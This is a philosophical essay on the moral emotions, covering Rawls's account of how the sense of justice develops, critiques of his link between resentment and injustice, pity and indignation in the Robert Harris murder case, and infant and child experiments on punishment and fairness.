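Rawls (1963) began to work out how people acquire this sense in an earlier essay, *The Sense of Justice*. The essay starts from Rousseau's claim in *Emile* that the sense of justice is a true sentiment of the heart, enlightened by reason, which grows naturally out of our earliest affections. It offers a "psychological construction" to show how this might be true. The construction draws on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's work on children's moral judgement and sets out three psychological laws, which Rawls takes up again in the book. He applies the laws only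 to what he calls a well-ordered society, where institutions are just and everyone knows it.

Children begin with a morality of authority. By Rawls's first law, if parents plainly love a child and look after him, he comes to love them, and not in order to get something from them. He cannot yet judge their rules, which often seem arbitrary to him. But because he loves and trusts his parents, he tends to see his disobedience as they do, and he wants to confess and make up. Rawls calls this authority guilt, and admits that it is sometimes hard to distinguish from fear of punishment or of losing his parents' love.

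At school and in games, children acquire a morality of association. They learn what makes a good classmate or a good sport, and that other people have different aims and points of view. Rawls thinks small children largely ignore motives and intentions when they judge actions because they are bad at seeing things from another person's point of view. The second law says that when others plainly do their part in a fair arrangement, a person comes to like and trust them. If he then lets them down, he feels association guilt. He wants to apologise and repair the harm, and finds it harder to be angry with others who do the same thing. If someone else lets them down, he feels resentment or indignation.

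Finally, people may acquire a morality of principles. According to the third law, someone who sees that just institutions have benefited him and the people he cares about comes to want to act on the principles of justice. He can now feel guilty about cheating a stranger. This matters in a large society, where, as Rawls says, "no citizen is a friend to all." Rawls thinks people first feel guilt, resentment and indignation in the strict sense at this stage, because they can now explain these feelings by citing principles of justice.

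This history complicates Rawls's claim about the egoists. Suppose a girl's teammate deliberately loses a match to spite the captain. By Rawls's own account, the girl can resent this, at least in a less strict sense, while she is still learning what a good teammate is and well before she cares about principles of justice as such. So for Crane to be unable to resent Fox, he must lack both such principles and any loyalty that Fox could betray. Rawls thinks Crane lacks both, but this makes him a much stranger person than an ordinary cheat, who usually has a family or a few friends.

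### What is innate and what is learned

Rawls treats the tendency to answer in kind as a basic part of human nature. In his view, we come to care about people because we see that they wish us well. He calls this "a deep psychological fact" and says that creatures who answered love with hate either never existed or must soon have died out. He gives no experimental evidence for this and argues mainly that cooperation would otherwise collapse.

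Rawls thinks the order of the stages of development comes from what people have to learn, which runs from simple commands to complicated principles. He does not claim that the stages are innate, and he leaves aside whether inborn tendencies influence them. Children have to learn the rules, the ideals attached to different roles, and how to see things from someone else's position. Even their love for their parents is a new desire, though they have the capacity for it from the start. Rawls calls the need to teach children moral attitudes one of the conditions of human life.

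So Rawls would deny that resentment, in his sense of the word, develops without teaching. He can agree with Reid that resentment contains the idea of justice and still think that people have to learn this idea, so he avoids the puzzle of how an untaught child could have it.

But a tendency to answer in kind should apply to injuries as well as kindness. In a note on the first law, Rawls quotes Rousseau's remark that attachment turns into love when someone plainly intends to help us, and aversion into hatred when someone plainly intends to harm us. A child could evidently respond to ill will in this way long before he had any principles. Rawls builds the sense of justice out of the tendency to return kindness and says little about the tendency to return injury, though the second looks most like resentment.

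Rawls's laws of moral development also make it hard to understand resentment in people who have known little justice. A slave has no just institutions to be attached to, yet he has more to resent than almost anyone. This does not refute Rawls, who says he is concerned only with the special case of a just society, but it does mean that his account of how the sense of justice develops cannot explain resentment in general.

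### Wallace's narrower list

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace ties resentment to obligation without relying on Rawls's theory of justice. As Russell explains in *Moral Sense and the Foundations of Responsibility*, Wallace thinks that to hold someone morally responsible is to hold them to moral expectations that one accepts. These expectations amount to obligations because moral reasons support them. We hold someone to an expectation if we are liable to feel resentment, indignation or guilt when a person breaches it, or if we believe such a feeling would be appropriate. So Marta can hold Colin to the rule about credit even when she is too tired to feel anything.

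Strawson listed gratitude, love, forgiveness and hurt feelings as reactive attitudes along with resentment, and it is not obvious what unites them. Wallace gives the reactive attitudes something definite in common by keeping only the feelings connected with a breached expectation. This excludes hurt feelings, since people can be hurt when nobody has breached anything. It also excludes gratitude, and Russell objects that Wallace's account of responsibility therefore covers blame but has no comparable place for positive feelings. Wallace replies that no particular positive emotion goes with morally worthy acts in the way that resentment goes with wrongs.

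Wallace's account is easier to satisfy than Rawls's. To resent Fox, Crane would only have to accept an obligation not to lie to buyers, rather than a whole conception of justice.

### Resentment without a wrong?

A three-year-old hugs one of his grandmothers, then refuses to hug the other and says, "No, I don't like her." The second grandmother may well be hurt. In *Hurt Feelings*, David Shoemaker (2019) uses cases like this to ask what would have followed if Strawson had started from hurt feelings instead of resentment. He answers that philosophers would not have arrived at the same conditions for responsibility, and he thinks this exposes a difficulty in their method. In another of his cases, a school principal who thinks the loudspeaker is off remarks that a football player is a terrible student. She did not mean the boy to hear, but the whole school hears it.

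Psychologists once thought that people's feelings are hurt mainly when someone they care about seems to value the relationship too little. Shoemaker reports that later studies found many other causes. Some people said a remark hurt because it was about something they could not change, or simply because it was true. Shoemaker concludes that hurt feelings do not require the other person to have shown ill will or had control over their actions.

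This shows that people can care a great deal about how others regard them without accusing anyone of injustice, but not that they can resent someone without such an accusation. The grandmother is hurt but presumably does not think the boy has wronged her, and Rawls says she would have to think so to resent him. Shoemaker himself separates pure hurt from resentment, though he accepts that many acts, such as cruel teasing, cause both. So his cases count against Strawson's mixed list more than against Rawls or Wallace.

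Alice MacLachlan, in *Unreasonable Resentments*, challenges Rawls more directly. She points out that people resent a dull job they cannot leave, depending on a carer, changes to their neighbourhood and even other people's haircuts, often without being able to name a right that anyone has violated. A defender of Rawls might say that deep down they see these things as moral injuries. MacLachlan replies that this is implausible for haircuts, and that it begs the question to insist that anyone who resents something must see it as a moral injury.

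MacLachlan's most difficult case for Rawls comes from the writer Dorothy Allison, who grew up poor in the American South. A group of liberal Anglicans invited Allison to talk about being a lesbian, and were welcoming and polite. She left angry and too depressed to cry, without knowing why. She recognised the contempt in their questions only later, so she could not have given the explanation that Rawls requires when she left. MacLachlan thinks this is common among people whose society has no words for what is being done to them. Their resentment may come before the moral claim and help them discover it.

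Rawls could reply that Allison already sensed the contempt but had not put it into words. This is plausible, but it weakens his test. He required a person to be prepared to explain her feeling by citing a wrong, and now it would be enough that she might later accept such an explanation. The reply also reverses the order of events, since Allison's anger led her to recognise the wrong.

Samuel Reis-Dennis (2021), in *Rank Offence*, thinks that resentment is mainly about power. He imagines a boy at primary school who sneers "Grandpa" at anyone wearing glasses. It would be silly for an adult to resent this, but a classmate's resentment seems reasonable. Reis-Dennis's explanation is that the boy can humiliate another child and turn the class against him, but can do nothing to an adult's standing. The usual explanation for the adult case, that the boy is too immature to be a proper target of resentment,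 doesn't account for the difference, because he is equally immature when he insults a classmate.

Children sometimes have power over adults. In Salem in 1692, Betty Parris, aged nine, and Abigail Williams, aged eleven, accused more than fifty people of witchcraft, and the authorities executed many of them. Reis-Dennis thinks the victims could fittingly resent the girls despite their ages. But if a small child picks up a gun and shoots someone, we may imagine how frightened and devastated he is, and our resentment may disappear. On this theory, pity can remove resentment because we see the offender as weak when we pity him and as too strong when we resent him.

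Rawls could accept most of these judgements. The insult harms the classmate more than it harms the adult, and the accusations at Salem were terrible wrongs, so power may matter because it affects how serious a wrong is. Power alone also cannot explain how resentment differs from envy. If Colin wins the promotion fairly, he has as much power over Marta as he would have had by cheating, but she has nothing to resent.

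Reis-Dennis agrees that resentment is fitting only if someone has violated a legitimate moral expectation, but he denies that resentment is about this violation. Yet he also assumes that whether an emotion is fitting depends on the accuracy of the thoughts that partly make it up. If Marta's resentment contained only the thought that Colin had gained power over her, that thought would be just as accurate after a fair promotion. It seems that she must also think he had no right to gain it the way he did. Reis-Dennis comes close to saying this when he describes resentment as a sense that someone has disturbed one's "rightful position".

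### Is the dispute about a word?

Defenders of Rawls can say that many of these cases involve frustration, anger or envy, and that people use the word "resentment" loosely. MacLachlan reports that the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson treat resentment as a "cognitive sharpening" of anger, meaning anger distinguished by certain thoughts. They also note that in ordinary English the word can mean a kind of envy.

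If they are right, resentment is to anger roughly what stage fright is to fear. Nobody can have stage fright without some idea of an audience, but a man who has never heard of theatres can be just as frightened as an actor. Similarly, Crane may be unable to resent Fox only because we don't call anger "resentment" unless it involves a certain thought. His anger could still be as strong as Marta's and come from the same natural emotion. To that extent, the disputes over whether Crane can resent Fox and whether someone can resent a haircut are verbal.

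But the thought of a wrong also affects how people behave, so the two kinds of anger differ in more than name. Marta may be satisfied if Colin admits what he did and apologises sincerely, while Crane has no use for an apology except as a sign that Fox might give him his money back. Marta expects Joan to be angry too, but Crane does not expect anyone to take his side. And if Marta remembers once taking credit for a trainee's work, she may feel less entitled to condemn Colin, whereas Crane is not embarrassed by the memory of his own frauds.

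The choice of word can also have consequences. MacLachlan borrows an example from the philosopher Alison Jaggar, of people who feel resentment rather than gratitude when they receive welfare payments. If we decide that their feeling is only envy or bad temper because they cannot state a moral complaint, we may never ask whether they have one. MacLachlan does not think that all such resentments are justified, but she worries that philosophers' definitions lead them to consider only complaints that people already recognise as moral and to dismiss the rest too early.

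"Presuppose" can mean three things, and Rawls needs the explanatory sense, in which people resent because they accept principles of justice. This may be true of some adults in a just society, but it is false as a general claim. Allison was angry before she could identify the wrong, and the girl on the team needs only an idea of loyalty to feel resentment. The claim about fittingness is much more plausible, at least for resentment that involves accusing someone of a moral wrong, and Reis-Dennis accepts it even though he thinks resentment is about power.

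A weaker version of the content claim still holds. MacLachlan accepts that a resentful person wants someone to answer for breaking a norm, though she thinks it may be a norm of manners or fashion. So resenting someone involves at least feeling that he had no business acting as he did. A person can feel this without a principle of justice and before she can put it into words. If Crane ever feels this about Fox, he resents him and no longer believes that everyone may do as he pleases.

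## A murderer who had been a victim: pity and indignation together

Reis-Dennis noticed that resentment at a small child who shoots someone may disappear once we imagine how frightened the child is. The case of Robert Harris is harder, because many people who learn about his childhood pity him and are still indignant at what he did. Gary Watson introduced the case in his 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*, quoting at length from a newspaper article about Harris. He describes the crime first and Harris's childhood several pages later.

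### The crime and the childhood

On 5 July 1978, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, both sixteen, were eating lunch in their car outside a fast-food restaurant in California before going fishing. Robert Harris, twenty-five, and his brother Daniel, eighteen, wanted a car for a bank robbery. Harris climbed in with a pistol and made the boys drive to a canyon. He promised not to hurt them and said he would leave some money in the car. John wished him good luck. As the boys walked away, Harris shot John in the back, chased Michael down a hill and killed him, then came back and killed John. About fifteen minutes later, he was eating one of the boys' hamburgers. He laughed at Daniel for feeling sick and said it would be fun to pose as policemen and tell the parents that their sons were dead.

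Most of the details come from Daniel, whom Harris's lawyer blamed at the trial for the worst of the crimes. Agule adds in *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers* that one of the policemen who arrested Harris for the robbery that day was Michael's father, who did not yet know his son was dead. Some other prisoners on death row disliked Harris so much that they planned a party for the day of his execution.

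Harris was born more than two months early, hours after his father kicked his pregnant mother in the stomach. His father denied that the child was his, beat him, and sometimes loaded a gun and told him to run. His mother blamed him for her injuries and poverty. When he tried to touch her, she pushed him away or hit him. His sister Barbara remembered him at ten, crying at the cinema when Bambi's mother died. At fourteen he went to a youth prison for stealing a car. He was raped there several times, and he twice cut his wrists. He later laughed while torturing cats and dogs.

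Watson thinks the first half of this story makes readers indignant and the second half makes them think "no wonder". The childhood explains how Harris became cruel, so it doesn't cast doubt on the judgement that he was cruel. Readers now feel sympathy for the boy and antipathy towards the man. Watson considers each response appropriate, but he finds that they don't combine into a single coherent attitude to Harris's whole life, which leaves readers ambivalent.

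Barbara Harris expressed this ambivalence about her brother Robert. She said that if anyone killed her sixteen-year-old son, she would do whatever it took to avenge him. But she still remembered Robert as a little boy asking for love, and could not say that she wanted him to die. Pete Wilson, the governor of California, spoke of his great compassion for "Robert Harris the child" but refused him clemency. These examples show that people can feel both pity and indignation, though not that everybody does or should. A reader who heard about the boy before hearing about the murders might also respond differently.

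### Neither excused nor exempt

None of the usual excuses applies to Harris. Nobody pushed or threatened him, he knew the gun was loaded, and he killed the boys after they had agreed to everything he asked.

An exemption looks more promising. Strawson mentions people who are "peculiarly unfortunate in [their] formative circumstances" alongside the deranged and the compulsive, and says that seeing someone this way tends, at least to some extent, to set him apart from resentment and indignation. But he does not explain why. Perhaps Harris's childhood left him incapable of friendship or of caring about moral reasons. Watson objects that the murders had already given us plenty of evidence of this incapacity, and that evidence did not soften our response. If the incapacity exempted Harris, it would also exempt an equally cruel man who had a happy childhood.

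Like McGeer, Watson thinks it makes little sense to direct resentment at someone who cannot understand the demand it expresses, such as a small child. The philosopher Lawrence Stern thought that when we disapprove of someone, we normally also believe he shares our principles or could come to share them. But Harris told one of his sisters that he had had his chance, had taken the road to hell, and had nothing more to say. If we could blame only people open to moral discussion, someone could escape blame by being evil enough. Watson rejects this conclusion. He thinks Harris understood the demand for decent treatment and defied it, which makes people more indignant.

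In *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998), Michael McKenna replies to Watson that blame requires only the capacity to take part in the moral community, and that Harris had to understand the community's values to mock them. This seems right, unless Harris's brain was badly damaged. At his sentencing, a psychiatrist diagnosed him with antisocial personality disorder, and doctors later offered evidence of fetal alcohol syndrome and brain damage. If these conditions had destroyed his ability to respond to moral reasons, he would be exempt from blame, as would anyone else without that ability, whatever the cause. Agule calls the medical record incomplete but thinks Harris's planning and attempts to avoid capture suggest he knew how others would see his acts.

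Agule also argues that if people were uncomfortable only because they were unsure whether Harris was responsible, their discomfort should end once they had settled that question. He thinks it would continue, because both blame and sympathy would still be fitting. This gives his view some support but doesn't prove it, because people's feelings don't always change when their judgments do. The man knocked down by Smith's runaway horse, for example, may stay angry even after he accepts that the rider was not at fault.

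Watson finds nothing in the story to support the claim that Harris's childhood made him bound to become a murderer and so not responsible at all. Harris was one of nine children, and Barbara said that most of them had managed to lead fairly normal lives, though she thought Robert had suffered longer and had less chance of recovering. When we think "no wonder" about what he became, we do not mean that it was inevitable.

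Watson says Harris's story induces in readers the thought that "I too am a potential evildoer." Someone who thinks this may feel less entitled to blame Harris, even without pitying him. McKenna answers that, given who we are now, most of us could not become like Harris. But this does not remove the worry about what we would have become with his parents. Watson raises a more interesting doubt: if nobody could have had different genes and still been the same person, it makes no sense to ask what I would have become with both Harris's genes and his upbringing. I can still ask what I would have become with his upbringing and my own genes, but few people are in a position to know.

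### Three accounts of pity

In the second book of his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle pairs pity at undeserved misfortune with indignation at undeserved good fortune. He says that we pity people for serious harms that we might expect to happen to us or someone close to us, and that pity and indignation come from the same good character. Both involve a judgement about what people deserve, so a person needs at least a rough sense of justice to feel either.

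Aristotle adds that no decent person will be pained when murderers are punished. His account therefore predicts pity for the beaten child but not for the man in the gas chamber. Governor Wilson's response fits this well, but Barbara's fits only if she thought her brother did not deserve to die.

Aristotle's account of indignation fits the case less well. Harris had almost no good fortune, deserved or undeserved. Aristotle could explain why it is disturbing that Harris cheerfully ate a dead boy's lunch. But people are indignant mainly at the killings, and they would be just as indignant if Harris had been miserable ever since. Aristotle separately describes anger as a response to a slight, but mostly one against the angry person or those close to him. His pairing of pity with indignation therefore leaves out the indignation that strangers feel at a murder.

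In the second book of the *Treatise*, Hume says we pity people through sympathy, when our idea of their suffering becomes so vivid that we begin to feel it ourselves. Pity therefore depends heavily on how near the suffering is and how clearly we imagine it, and does not require us to judge whether the person deserves it. Hume observes that people tend to feel kindly towards criminals on their way to the scaffold, and even imagine them to be unusually handsome. So, unlike Aristotle, he would expect some people to pity Harris at his execution, whatever they thought he deserved.

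Hume also thinks that weak sympathy with suffering can turn into contempt. People look down on someone who is rather poor, but they pity a beggar whose misery is great or vividly described. A reader who hears only that Harris "had a difficult childhood" may therefore despise him for making excuses, while one who reads about the boy reaching for his mother's arm is more likely to pity him. But if the scene is too horrible, Hume thinks the horror prevents kindness, as when people watch a man being broken on the rack. This could explain why some readers have no pity for Harris while picturing the canyon. Watson also notes that hardly anything of the sensitive child survived in the man, so it is hard to sympathize with him unless one knew the child or keeps him firmly in mind.

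Vividness is only part of the explanation. Suppose Harris had had loving parents but a painful illness that lasted throughout his childhood. A vivid description of the illness would make us pity him, but it would not make us think "no wonder" about the murders. Watson suggests that the difference is that Harris refused others the consideration that people had refused him. His mistreatment therefore gave him a reason for his cruelty, though a terrible one, as well as causing it. Watson takes his wish to kill policemen after the murders as a sign that he was hitting back at the whole moral order. On this view, Harris had a grievance and took it out on two boys who had nothing to do with it.

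Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that pity comes before reflection and morality. In his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), he describes it as a natural reluctance to see any sentient being suffer, especially another human, and he finds signs of it in animals, such as horses that avoid treading on a living body. He says that reflection can weaken pity, and gives the example of a philosopher who hears someone being murdered under his window and need only cover his ears and argue with himself a little to quiet his pity.

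Rousseau considers pity natural but thinks that resentment, apart from a reflexive anger, arises from social life. In his conjectural history, the earliest humans regarded violence as damage to be repaired rather than an injury to be punished, and if they retaliated at all, they did so at once and without thinking, like a dog biting a stone thrown at it. People began to see contempt in deliberate wrongs only after they came to value one another's esteem, and they often found the contempt harder to bear than the harm. This account conflicts with Hume's view that the desire to punish an enemy is an instinct.

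The boy who cried over Bambi's mother at ten had already spent years among other people, so his tears do not show that pity arises without social learning. They do look like an example of the pity Rousseau describes, which people around the boy then destroyed. Rousseau's account predicts that readers will pity the child, and the two boys in the canyon, before they consider what anyone deserves, but it doesn't determine how they should respond to Harris after thinking about it. In *Emile*, Rousseau says that pity must extend to all mankind and give way to justice, and that pity for the wicked is a great cruelty to other people. Smith said much the same about mercy to the guilty.

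Hume and Rousseau seem right that someone can pity without any idea of desert, because people pity the sick and the bereaved without asking what they deserve. But some pity does involve a sense of justice, which Aristotle explains and Hume and Rousseau leave out. To think of Harris as a victim of cruelty, and not merely as an unhappy child, is to think about how his parents should have treated him.

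### Does pity withdraw the demand?

Strawson says the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a person to manage or treat, can include pity. A doctor who pities the adult Harris as a ruined man might no longer expect anything of him. But when we pity the child, we usually think his parents owed him better, and so we see him as someone with claims on others. Watson adds that because Harris is a vile man, we cannot and should not treat him as we would a rabid dog.

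We may stop making demands of Harris for reasons that have nothing to do with pity. In *Responsibility and the Limits of Good and Evil*, Robert Wallace (2019; not R. Jay Wallace) imagines a boy called Charles who keeps cheating at baseball and ignores all complaints. Eventually the other children stop trying to penalise him and no longer let him play. They have given up on getting him to respond, but they still think he cheated. Robert Wallace argues that we can likewise stop addressing demands to Harris while still holding him blameworthy. If he is right, we can still judge that Harris violated a demand even when nobody expects him to listen.

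Pity can also lead people to give up a complaint without deciding that it was mistaken. In another of Wallace's examples, Tom insults his colleague Tanya after losing an important account through no fault of his own. Tanya may think that resentment would be appropriate but feel only sympathy. Allais argues in *Freedom and Forgiveness* that resentment can be warranted without being obligatory. Tanya can therefore let the insult go and still believe that Tom owed her better.

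However, Tom insulted Tanya, whereas Harris did nothing to the people who read about him. Tanya is free to overlook an insult to herself, but it is much less clear that readers are free to overlook the murder of somebody else's sons. According to Wallace, McKenna thinks we owe it to the victims to blame Harris, even if we should do so with compassion.

Juries sometimes act on both feelings. Agule mentions Jeremy Gross, who shot and killed a shop clerk during a robbery. After hearing a great deal about his terrible history, the jury sentenced him to life in prison instead of death. The jurors evidently still held him responsible, since they imposed a severe punishment. It is less clear whether pity moved them to be merciful or his history convinced them that he deserved less punishment.

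### Rivals, one concern, or separate responses

Pity and indignation often seem to be rivals, so that the more we feel of one, the less we feel of the other. Agule explains why. Blame makes us want to punish Harris, notice his malice and overlook anything that might excuse him. When we sympathize with him, we want to help him, and we notice his suffering but overlook his part in what went wrong. We cannot attend closely to everything at once. The two feelings also lead us to see the same facts differently, so his suffering in prison looks good when we blame him and regrettable when we sympathize.

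The practical conflict is less certain. Agule acknowledges that a prison might punish a man by locking him up and also give him therapy. He suggests that the impulses may still clash if blaming Harris involves wanting to make him worse off than he is now and sympathizing with him involves wanting to make him better off, but he leaves it to psychologists to test whether people's impulses work like this. He also thinks the conflict is worst when both feelings are strongest. Barbara Harris could be angry about the murders and sorry for her brother for years, and both feelings could be fitting, even if she could not give her full attention to both at once.

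Pity and indignation could instead both come from concern for victims, which can make us indignant at someone in one part of a story and sorry for him in an earlier part. Pity for John and Michael makes us indignant at Harris, and pity for Harris as a child makes us indignant at his parents. But his father had come home from the Second World War with shell shock, and his mother had grown up in severe poverty and lived with a violent husband. A reader who learns this may begin to pity them too.

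This explains the Harris case well, but it does not cover all pity or all indignation. We can pity someone with cancer when nobody has done anything wrong. We can also be indignant at a failed plot to rob a wealthy bank when there is nobody to pity. Watson imagines a killer who had a loving upbringing and murders for pleasure. We would be indignant at him without the pity that complicates our response to Harris, at least until somebody found a disease or defect that made him look like a victim too.

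Pity and indignation therefore seem best treated as separate responses that often have a common source. Pity requires only that someone is suffering, though it can include the thought that he does not deserve to. Indignation requires the thought that someone did wrong. When one person wrongs another, concern for the victim can produce both pity for the victim and indignation at the wrongdoer, and the two feelings reinforce each other because they have different objects. When the wrongdoer is himself a victim, both feelings are directed at him and they conflict. Experiments in which adults bargain over money have since tried to separate care for a victim from concern for fairness.

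Joan can therefore pity Colin if the directors sack him and he breaks down, and still be indignant that he stole Marta's work. This is easier for her than for someone reading about Harris, because Colin's distress comes after his offence and doesn't explain it. She can think that he deserved to lose his job and still be sorry to see him crying at his desk, though Aristotle would say that she should not pity him if he deserved to lose it.

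## A struck infant and a monkey refused a grape: is the response innate?

In *Emile* (1762), Rousseau describes a baby who kept crying until his nurse hit him. The baby went silent at once. Rousseau thought the blow had frightened him and that he would grow up servile, but the baby was choking with rage. His face turned blue, and then he screamed so bitterly that Rousseau thought he might die. Rousseau writes that if he had ever doubted "the innate sense of justice and injustice in man's heart", this case would have convinced him. He was sure that a drop of boiling liquid falling on the child's hand by chance would have hurt him less than this slight blow, because the nurse clearly meant to hurt him.

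### What the baby's rage could show

Rousseau saw the baby slapped but only imagined the drop falling on him. Even if he was right about how the baby would have reacted to the drop, a slap differs from a burn in more than intention. The baby was already upset, and he had probably learned that crying brings someone to help him. This time it brought a slap from the person who usually comforted him, perhaps with a shout and an angry face. Butler would have called the baby's rage sudden anger, which requires no thought of a wrong, and Smith would have compared it to a child's anger at a stone.

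Rousseau did not believe babies know right from wrong. A little later in the book he says that only reason teaches us good and evil, and that a small child will strangle a bird without knowing what he is doing. He adds that before the age of reason there is no morality in our actions, though there sometimes is in our feelings about what other people do to us. So in his view a child can feel an injustice to himself before he has any idea that he could commit one. He also thinks children who meet resistance only from things, and never from other people's wills, do not become angry. His account of the baby is hard to reconcile with his earlier *Discourse*, which traced resentment to the wish for other people's esteem, because the baby was surely too young to have that wish.

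Rousseau's claim would gain support if babies reacted more angrily to an intended harm than to an equally painful accident. Such a reaction would be close to what Strawson calls resentment, a response to ill will. It would not yet amount to a sense of justice, because a baby might hate malice without any idea of how people ought to treat one another. Signs of such an idea would include expecting people to share fairly and reacting when somebody else is the victim, since a baby who objects only to her own losses may simply dislike losing.

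Psychologists cannot strike infants to test this, but they can compare how a baby responds to an adult who teases her with a toy and to one who keeps dropping it by accident. The best-known infant experiments on morality, however, show the baby how one character treats another, so they bear more on indignation than on resentment. Animal experiments bear more on resentment, because the monkey or ape being tested is usually the one that gets the worse deal.

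### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 the psychologists Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that babies too young to talk prefer characters who help others to characters who hinder them. In one version, a character tries to climb a hill, and a second character helps it up while a third pushes it back down. The experimenter then offers the baby the helper and the hinderer and notes which one the baby reaches for.

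A baby who reliably reaches for the helper is evaluating the characters, in the sense that their actions affect which one she likes. But the procedure doesn't measure anger. She can prefer the helper without thinking that the hinderer wronged anyone, just as people can prefer a cheerful waiter to a gloomy one without thinking that the gloomy one treated them unjustly.

Later attempts to find the preference have often failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin about the procedure and tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months with animated films. Sixteen reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, did not find the preference either, in a much larger replication across many laboratories. The study was part of ManyBabies,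 a consortium of more than 800 researchers that repeats infant experiments.

A failed replication can mean that the preference does not exist or that the method is too crude to detect it. Babies have short attention spans and can do very little. According to *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a 2026 review of the consortium's first ten years, some infant findings replicate well and others do not, and current methods have limits that larger samples cannot overcome.

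*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) did find that babies looked longer at the helper, though the results were mixed when the characters behaved inconsistently. The paper suggests that looking may be a less noisy measure than a single reach, and that its story about a ball may produce a larger effect than the story about the hill. But a long look is also harder to interpret than a reach. In experiments on sharing, researchers take a long look as a sign of surprise, and a baby might look longer at a helper for reasons other than liking it. It is therefore still uncertain whether babies in their first year prefer helpers.

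### Dropping a stone on the aggressor

Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, gave eight-month-olds a way to act against an aggressor. Each baby sat on her mother's lap in front of a screen while an eye tracker followed her gaze. Whenever she looked steadily at an object for half a second, a stone fell and crushed it. After practising on plain coloured circles, she had ten trials with two geometric figures with eyes, and crushed whichever she looked at. She then watched three showings of a 20-second film in which one figure repeatedly hit and crashed into the other, followed by ten more trials with the same two figures.

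After the film, the 24 babies looked more often at the aggressor. The odds that a baby would pick it roughly doubled, but the evidence was weak, since the data were only about two and a half times as probable if the film had made a difference as if it had made none. The researchers also excluded eleven other babies, four for fussiness and seven because they looked to the left nearly every time. So they repeated the experiment with another 24 babies. The odds again more than doubled, and the data were about 24 times as probable if the film had made a difference.

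In between, they ran three experiments to rule out simpler explanations, each with 24 new babies. One tested whether the babies just liked looking at the aggressor. Something soft landed gently on the figure instead of crushing it, and the babies no longer favoured the aggressor. Another tested whether they merely expected something bad to happen to the aggressor. The stone was equally likely to hit either figure, wherever the baby looked, and again the babies did not favour the aggressor after the film. This suggests that in the original version the babies had noticed that their own gaze brought the stone down.

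The remaining control matters most for calling the babies' response moral, but it is less convincing. The babies might have been reacting to an unpleasant collision without understanding that one figure was attacking the other. To test this, the researchers removed the figures' eyes and made them move like lifeless objects. The babies then showed no clear change, but the evidence for this was weak, and the difference from the original experiments was too uncertain to rule out chance. Kanakogi and colleagues suggest that some babies still saw the objects as alive.

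These babies had lost nothing, so they could not have been resentful. If the experiment shows anything like a reactive attitude, it is an early relative of indignation. But the researchers did not measure anger, and they say they do not know whether the babies knew they were punishing anyone. They also suggest that the babies may have seen that the victim was battered and thought the other figure should get the same. That would be an expectation of equal treatment, without blame. It is safest to say that the babies evaluated the aggressor and acted on that evaluation.

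The researchers think their results make it likely that people's main motives for punishing wrongdoers are intrinsic rather than culturally learned. Nobody has taught an eight-month-old about bullies, but she has had eight months to find out what hurts and who is gentle with her, and a baby can learn from that experience without a teacher. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the response develops without teaching than that it is unlearned.

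Concern for the victim appears at about the same age. In *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants*, Kanakogi, Okumura and colleagues (2013) showed ten-month-olds a similar attack and found that they preferred the victim to the aggressor. The babies might only have been avoiding the aggressor, so a second experiment added a neutral object. They preferred the victim to the neutral object, and the neutral object to the aggressor. The researchers call this rudimentary sympathy, meaning something closer to pity than to what Hume and Smith called sympathy. A baby can prefer the victim without being pained at all, but the finding still fits the view that pity for a victim and indignation at the offender often have a common source, since the same brief scene seems to make babies favour one party and turn against the other.

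Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues mention earlier experiments with older children. In these, 19-month-olds took treats away from a character who had behaved badly, and six-year-olds gave up something of their own to punish a person who had shared unfairly. When children can either take a stolen item away from the thief or return it to its owner, they tend to return it, so their wish to help the victim seems at least as strong as their wish to punish.

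### Equal shares

An attack is a fairly crude wrong, and Hume and Reid argued mostly about property. The nearest thing to property in the infant experiments is sharing. *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference* describes an experiment by Sloane, Baillargeon and Premack (2012) in which 19-month-old infants watched someone hand out two items to two puppets. The infants looked longer when one puppet got both items than when each got one. Other researchers have found similar expectations at 15 and 16 months.

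If a long look indicates surprise, these infants expected equal shares, but the experiments provide no evidence that unequal shares made them angry. People can expect something without thinking it ought to happen. Snow in May, for example, is surprising, but nobody considers it unjust. The infants could also have learned this pattern from meals, since by 15 months many children have sat through hundreds at which somebody gave everyone a portion.

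Anger becomes relevant when the child is one of the recipients. In the usual task, an experimenter proposes an unequal division of sweets between the child and another child. The first child can accept the division or reject it, in which case neither gets any. Psychologists call a dislike of such divisions inequity aversion. It is disadvantageous when the child objects to having less and advantageous when she objects to having more. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) reports that the aversion to having less emerges at about four and the aversion to having more at about eight. At around four, children are also visibly displeased by unequal shares.

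The aversion to having less than others seems to be universal. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) reports that in every culture studied, children as young as four will give something up to avoid a worse share than another child's. Blake and colleagues (2015) compared children in seven societies and found this aversion in all of them, but found an aversion to having more than others in only some.

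The age at which children object to having more also varies. *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) tested 120 Finnish children aged four to eight. Six- to eight-year-olds preferred to throw a spare item away rather than keep it and end up with more than someone else, and in this study so did five-year-olds. Among adults, the aversion seems to depend on what is being divided. In *Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality*, 104 adults played a version of the children's game. They objected relatively more strongly to having less when dividing tokens and to having more when dividing sweets, although the statistical evidence for this pattern was borderline.

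By the age of four, most children have heard a great deal about sharing and taking turns, so the evidence does not quite show that their objection to having less than others is innate. It is more plausible that the objection to having more comes from culture, since a rule against taking more than one's share is the sort of convention Hume had in mind.

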